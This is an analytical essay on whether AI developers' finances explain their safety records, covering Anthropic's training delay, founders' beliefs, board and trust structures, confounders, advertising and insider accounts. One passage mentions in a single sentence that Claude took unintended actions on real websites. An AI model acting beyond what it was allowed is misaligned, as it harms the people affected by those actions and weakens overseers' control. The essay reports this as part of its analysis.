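Anthropic delayed training its next model when it had more money than ever. On 30 November, eleven days after its stock market listing, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off the main training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models reliably follow their developers' intentions). It would also release no new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

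Anthropic's delay is the strongest example supporting the idea that money allows restraint. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and Anthropic's policy didn't clearly require it. The company had just received about $117.6 billion, so it could afford to wait, although its new shareholders might have preferred that it didn't.

But the timing fits other explanations almost as well. In October Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and OpenAI had already paused twice. Anthropic, too, was short of computing power, so postponing a large training run could free chips for its customers. Given why Amodei left OpenAI, he may also have wanted to do this for years. In that case, money let him act on a belief he already held, and it might not have had the same effect at xAI.

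The delay's effect is also uncertain. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI may develop, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, which is probably one reason the estimated effect is so small.

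The estimate covers only when dangerous models will arrive. Anthropic's stated aim was to be better prepared for them, and six weeks of security work could help with that even if the models arrive at almost the same time. But a delay that barely changes when the next dangerous model arrives may also do little to weaken Anthropic's competitive position, so it is weaker evidence that the company sacrificed something for safety than its length suggests.

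## Founders, culture and other rival explanations

Two gaps in the safety grades have little to do with where a company's money comes from. Anthropic has the best grade of the five developers and xAI the worst, though both grew using investors' money. Google DeepMind did better than Meta, though both spend advertising profits. xAI's debts may explain part of its poor result, but a cash shortage doesn't explain Meta's, since Meta had plenty of cash.

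Companies' leaders are an obvious alternative explanation, because they differ in what they believe about the dangers of AI and in how easily anyone can overrule them.

### What the leaders believe

Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Musk gave a figure of 10% to 20% in 2024. The heads of the best-graded and worst-graded companies therefore say they are about equally worried. In March 2023, Musk both registered the company that became xAI and signed an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months.

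Musk and Amodei disagree about what would make AI safe. When Musk launched xAI, he argued that the safest AI would be as curious as possible, because a curious AI would find humanity too interesting to destroy. He has also said that training models to be politically correct is dangerous. Someone who thinks this way has less reason to want the refusals and filters that other developers regard as safeguards. Amodei thinks that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful developers should be among the leaders. This gives him a reason to test models, but also a reason to keep up with competitors.

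Leaders' beliefs better fit the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta. In May 2023 Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Amodei signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but Mark Zuckerberg did not. He had called predictions of doom "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, though by 2025 he accepted that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

A leader who fears AI can still hurry to build it. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that this ambition distorts DeepMind's mission.

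### Who can overrule them

A leader's beliefs matter most when nobody can overrule that leader. Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025 while owning about 13% of its shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Musk controlled xAI and now controls it through SpaceX. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider the public good, but it had given up that status by May 2024.

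Meta and xAI have the two lowest grades of the five companies, and they are the only two that each have one person firmly in control. Control therefore fits the ranking better than funding does. But even if control had no effect on grades, these two would take the bottom places one time in ten by chance, and such a pattern is easy to find after seeing the results.

**Anthropic** divides control between its founders and a trust. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares. The seven founders jointly hold one, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds the other, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the founders designed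 the trust to gain its board seats gradually.

The founders' share gives them no money, and selling more stock to the public doesn't weaken it. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share disappears if the group has fewer than three founders left for 90 days. Until then, public shareholders generally can't decide any vote, so the founders can delay a model or rush one out even if shareholders object.

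They also have a personal financial interest. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price of $83. They have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

The trust may be a weaker check than its powers suggest. Popular AI notes that trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they act mainly by choosing directors. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trustees.

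OpenAI gives its nonprofit foundation the power to appoint every director, and the foundation's safety committee can veto decisions about safety. But Gioino (2026) reports in *Harvard Law* that nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, says Altman selected the current board.

OpenAI's directors have tried to overrule Altman once, when they fired him in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. The directors who had worried most about safety then lost their seats. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Staff culture can protect safety, but in this case staff pressure helped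 defeat the directors who said they were protecting it.

Google DeepMind has lost much of the independence that its founders wanted. Google promised an ethics board when it bought the lab in 2014, but DeepMind never revealed who sat on it. In April 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab. Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 and became its chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, does not have the chief executive title and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

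Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that Google was partly absorbing the lab. Google replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy over its research.

In 2026 the American defence department asked several of these developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Google agreed in April, and OpenAI and xAI signed similar deals. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, even though it was losing money. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk.

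People disagree about whether military use is a safety question. Google, which had ample profits, accepted the customer's terms, while Anthropic, which was losing money, rejected them. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. The two companies' choices seem to have depended more on who made the decision than on who needed the revenue.

According to a critical commentary in Fortune (2026), AI safety depends on whether "the right individual has good judgment on a particular Tuesday". The law professors Fan and Nguyen want the law to require AI start-ups to have board safety committees. A rule limited to start-ups would leave out Meta, where Zuckerberg's control is at least as strong as a start-up founder's.

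### How founders chose their funding

DeepMind's sale in 2014 shows how founders' views can determine a company's finances. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. DeepMind also rejected an offer from Musk. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it convincingly promised enough computing power.

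If Hassabis had accepted the highest offer, DeepMind would have joined Meta, and the two parent-backed developers might have very different grades today. The gap between their grades may partly reflect which company his lab wanted to join.

Researchers call this *self-selection*, which happens when the subjects of a comparison choose their own group. It can completely hide a real effect of money. Suppose careful founders add 0.5 points to a company's safety grade, and depending on investors subtracts 0.3. Suppose also that 80% of independent developers have careful founders, but only 20% of parent-backed ones do.

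| | Independent developers | Parent-backed developers |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from careful founders | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Loss from depending on investors | 0.3 | 0 |
| Net change in grade | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The two groups get the same average grade, although depending on investors lowers the grade of every company that does it.

Self-selection can also work the other way and make independent companies look less safe. Independence attracts founders who dislike having a boss, and some of them, possibly including Musk, may also dislike safety rules. Amodei and Musk are both in the independent group, so it is unclear whether self-selection raises or lowers its average safety.

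Staff also choose which companies to work for. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to help found a public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. But a Google DeepMind employee told Nolan that many colleagues were moving to labs about to list on the stock market, and other staff said the hope of getting rich was one reason. Independent developers therefore attract both people who want to put the mission before profit and people who want valuable shares.

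Founders who care about safety don't always give outsiders power over them. Gioino describes Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati as safety-focused researchers who left OpenAI to start their own companies, but neither created anything like Anthropic's trust.

The usual way to deal with a confounder such as governance is to compare companies whose governance is equally strong. That comparison would mislead if a need for money had already changed the governance. Fried thinks it did at OpenAI. He says its founders chose to start a nonprofit, but the later structure was the best they could do given their need for funds, whereas Anthropic's founders could have chosen any structure they liked.

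OpenAI's governance may therefore be a *mediator*, a step through which a cause has its effect. If the need for money weakened OpenAI's governance, and weaker governance led to safety lapses, then comparing OpenAI only with companies whose governance is equally weak would leave out this indirect effect of money. At Anthropic, governance looks more like a confounder, because the founders' views shaped both the structure and the decision to rely on investors. The same adjustment for governance would therefore not be right for both companies.

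### When safety affects the money

Safety can also affect how much money a company has. Daniela Amodei has argued that the market will reward safe AI because business customers want products they can trust. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's dispute with the defence department could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or buy nothing.

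Anthropic had the best safety grade in 2026, when it became rich, but its grade was about as good in the summer of 2025, when it was much poorer. Its new wealth therefore doesn't seem to explain the grade. Its safety practices may have helped it sell to businesses, though the quality of its coding tools probably mattered more. Separating the two effects would require knowing what customers would have paid for an equally capable model from a company with a worse reputation.

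Safety can also cost a company money. Anthropic lost government customers by refusing the defence department's terms. It challenged the supply-chain designation in court and largely won before a district judge in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

Governance designed for safety might also make investors less willing to invest. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, even against Unilever's wishes. In 2021 those directors decided to stop the brand's Israeli licensee from selling its ice cream.

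The decision led to boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawals by state pension funds. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months, though other things may have contributed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights, the opposite of what they had wanted.

Investors who fear a similar fight may pay less for shares in a company whose directors or trustees can put a mission before profit. A company could then be short of money because it took safety seriously, and a study might wrongly conclude that the shortage made it careful. The effect can't be very large, however, since Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November 2026 with its trust in place.

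OpenAI may provide a clearer test. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI may ask state officials to change the agreement that governs the foundation's control if the company's structure prevents it from listing at a reasonable price. If OpenAI did this and the foundation lost its veto over safety decisions, that would be unusually direct evidence that a need for money had weakened a safeguard.

### Other differences between the companies

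The table lists other differences that could distort a comparison by making the independent developers look less safe or safer than they are, which would exaggerate or hide the effect of money, respectively.

| Difference | Direction of bias | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer or business customers | Hides the effect. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it deals with fewer children and distressed users. | Compare one kind of product, such as coding tools |
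| Number of users | Exaggerates it in raw counts, because ChatGPT's huge audience gives OpenAI more incidents. | Count incidents per million similar conversations |
| Legal exposure | Exaggerates it. Alphabet and Meta have more to lose in court, so they may take more care or keep fewer records of harm. | See who changes after a large verdict or a new law |
| Company age | Exaggerates it. xAI was about two years old when it released Grok 4 and had less time to develop procedures. | Compare xAI in 2025 with Anthropic in 2023 |
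| Distance from the frontier | Could go either way. A developer that is behind has a reason to hurry, but a weaker model needs fewer tests. | Compare one developer's releases when it was ahead and when it was behind |
| Open release of models | Hides it. Meta could not monitor or withdraw the models that it let anyone download. | Leave out open models and measures of weight security |
| Rivalry felt by all | None if it affects everyone equally. Exaggerates it if developers that live on model sales feel it more. | See whether others slow down when a leading developer does |

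Two of these differences, distance from the frontier and rivalry, were visible at Google in 2026. By August its best released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese developers on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks "because it is a race". When Kavukcuoglu took over, he told staff that the lab had to work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

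Alphabet's profits didn't protect the lab's staff from the pressure to hurry, but they probably made falling behind less dangerous for the company. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without it. Missing three dates in a row might have hurt OpenAI or Anthropic far more. Nolan's sources blamed the delays on Google's neglect of coding, not on extra safety tests, so the delays don't show that Google used its financial freedom to be careful.

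### Advertising and the need for revenue

Hassabis was answering a question about advertising when he said Google DeepMind felt no pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". Putting advertisements in a chatbot gives the company a reason to keep people talking to it, though it isn't a safety lapse. The decision is a useful comparison because people often attribute it to a need for money.

OpenAI looks like the clearest case. Altman called advertising a last resort in 2024, but the company began testing it in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI could have waited, because investors were about to commit a record $122 billion. But it expected large losses and was preparing to list its shares, and both gave it a reason to show that it could earn money from people who don't pay for ChatGPT.

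Musk was more direct about the motive when he told advertisers in August 2025 that xAI would let them appear in Grok's answers. He said the company had to find a way to pay for its expensive chips. Leaders rarely connect a product decision so openly with the need for money, and xAI may really have been short of it.

Meta was not short of money, but it too began using its AI products for advertising. Since December 2025, it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose which ads they see. Selling ads is its main business, so it already had advertisers and the technology.

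Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertisements, although it was still making losses, arguing that ads would conflict with Claude's duty to act in its users' interest. The promise cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, since Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer free users. It was also good marketing against ChatGPT.

Google's patience had a similar explanation. Hassabis could wait to put advertisements in the Gemini app because Google was already earning money from the ones beside the AI answers in its search engine.

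In early 2026, OpenAI and Meta used their chatbots for advertising, while Anthropic and Google's Gemini app did not. Each pair includes one cash-constrained company and one cash-rich one. The kind of customers a company has and the other products it sells explain this split better than its cash does.

### What insiders say about money

Leaders have reasons to make their motives sound good, so some of their statements deserve more trust than others. A statement is good evidence only if the leader would have been much less likely to make it if it were false.

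Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Google DeepMind is under no pressure to earn money. Suppose also that its leader would deny any pressure 90% of the time if there were none and 60% of the time if there were some. He might deny real pressure because a patient lab appeals to researchers and customers. After hearing a denial, the outsider should raise the chance that there is no pressure only from 50% to 60%.

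An embarrassing admission can be much more informative. Suppose a leader under pressure admits it three times in ten, while a leader under no pressure claims to feel it once in twenty. An outsider who was 50% confident that the pressure is real should be about 86% confident after hearing the admission. These invented numbers illustrate why Hassabis's remark is weaker evidence than it first seems.

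Amodei made such an admission in February 2026, when he said that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with profits. The remark partly served his interests, since it also presented Anthropic as doing more for safety than its competitors. He also favours regulation, which is easier to justify if companies can't resist commercial pressure on their own.

A memo that Amodei wrote to staff in July 2025, which WIRED obtained and published, is better evidence because he didn't intend it for the public. He explained why Anthropic would consider taking investment from Gulf states, although he disliked enriching dictators. He wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He thought staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without money from the region. The memo shows a need for money changing which investors Anthropic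 was willing to consider, not its safety tests.

Former staff at independent developers have described similar pressures. Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, because the team lacked computing power at times while the company spent heavily on other things. But OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, so the shortage also reflected a decision about priorities.

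Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left OpenAI in February 2026 over its advertising plans. She accepted that AI is expensive and that advertising can help pay for it, but feared the company would have a growing incentive to break its own rules. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned the same month. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He mentioned pressure to set aside what matters most, but didn't say it came from a lack of money.

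People who left the richer companies tell a comparable story. Alex Turner resigned in June 2026 over the defence deal, after more than two years on Google DeepMind's safety team. He said he had argued against the deal internally for months without success. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told the US Senate in 2021 that the company's leaders knew how to make its products safer but put their "astronomical profits" first. She was talking about social networks, not chatbots, but Facebook had more money than it needed.

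Haugen's complaint shows how easy it is to confuse the pursuit of profit with a shortage of money. Employees of both cash-rich and cash-constrained companies can honestly say that their company put money before safety, but only some of those companies would have acted differently if they had been richer.

The public also may not hear from a fair sample of former staff. Until 2024 OpenAI made departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic had similar clauses in its severance agreements and withdrew them only after OpenAI was criticised. It also argues that fundraising and competition influence Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. Many former employees of independent developers also still own shares, which gives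 them a reason to keep quiet about any lapse that would lower the share price.

A company's statements to investors can also understate its commitment to safety. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he inferred that it wouldn't slow down on its own. Five weeks later, with the listing complete, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for its competitors to do the same.
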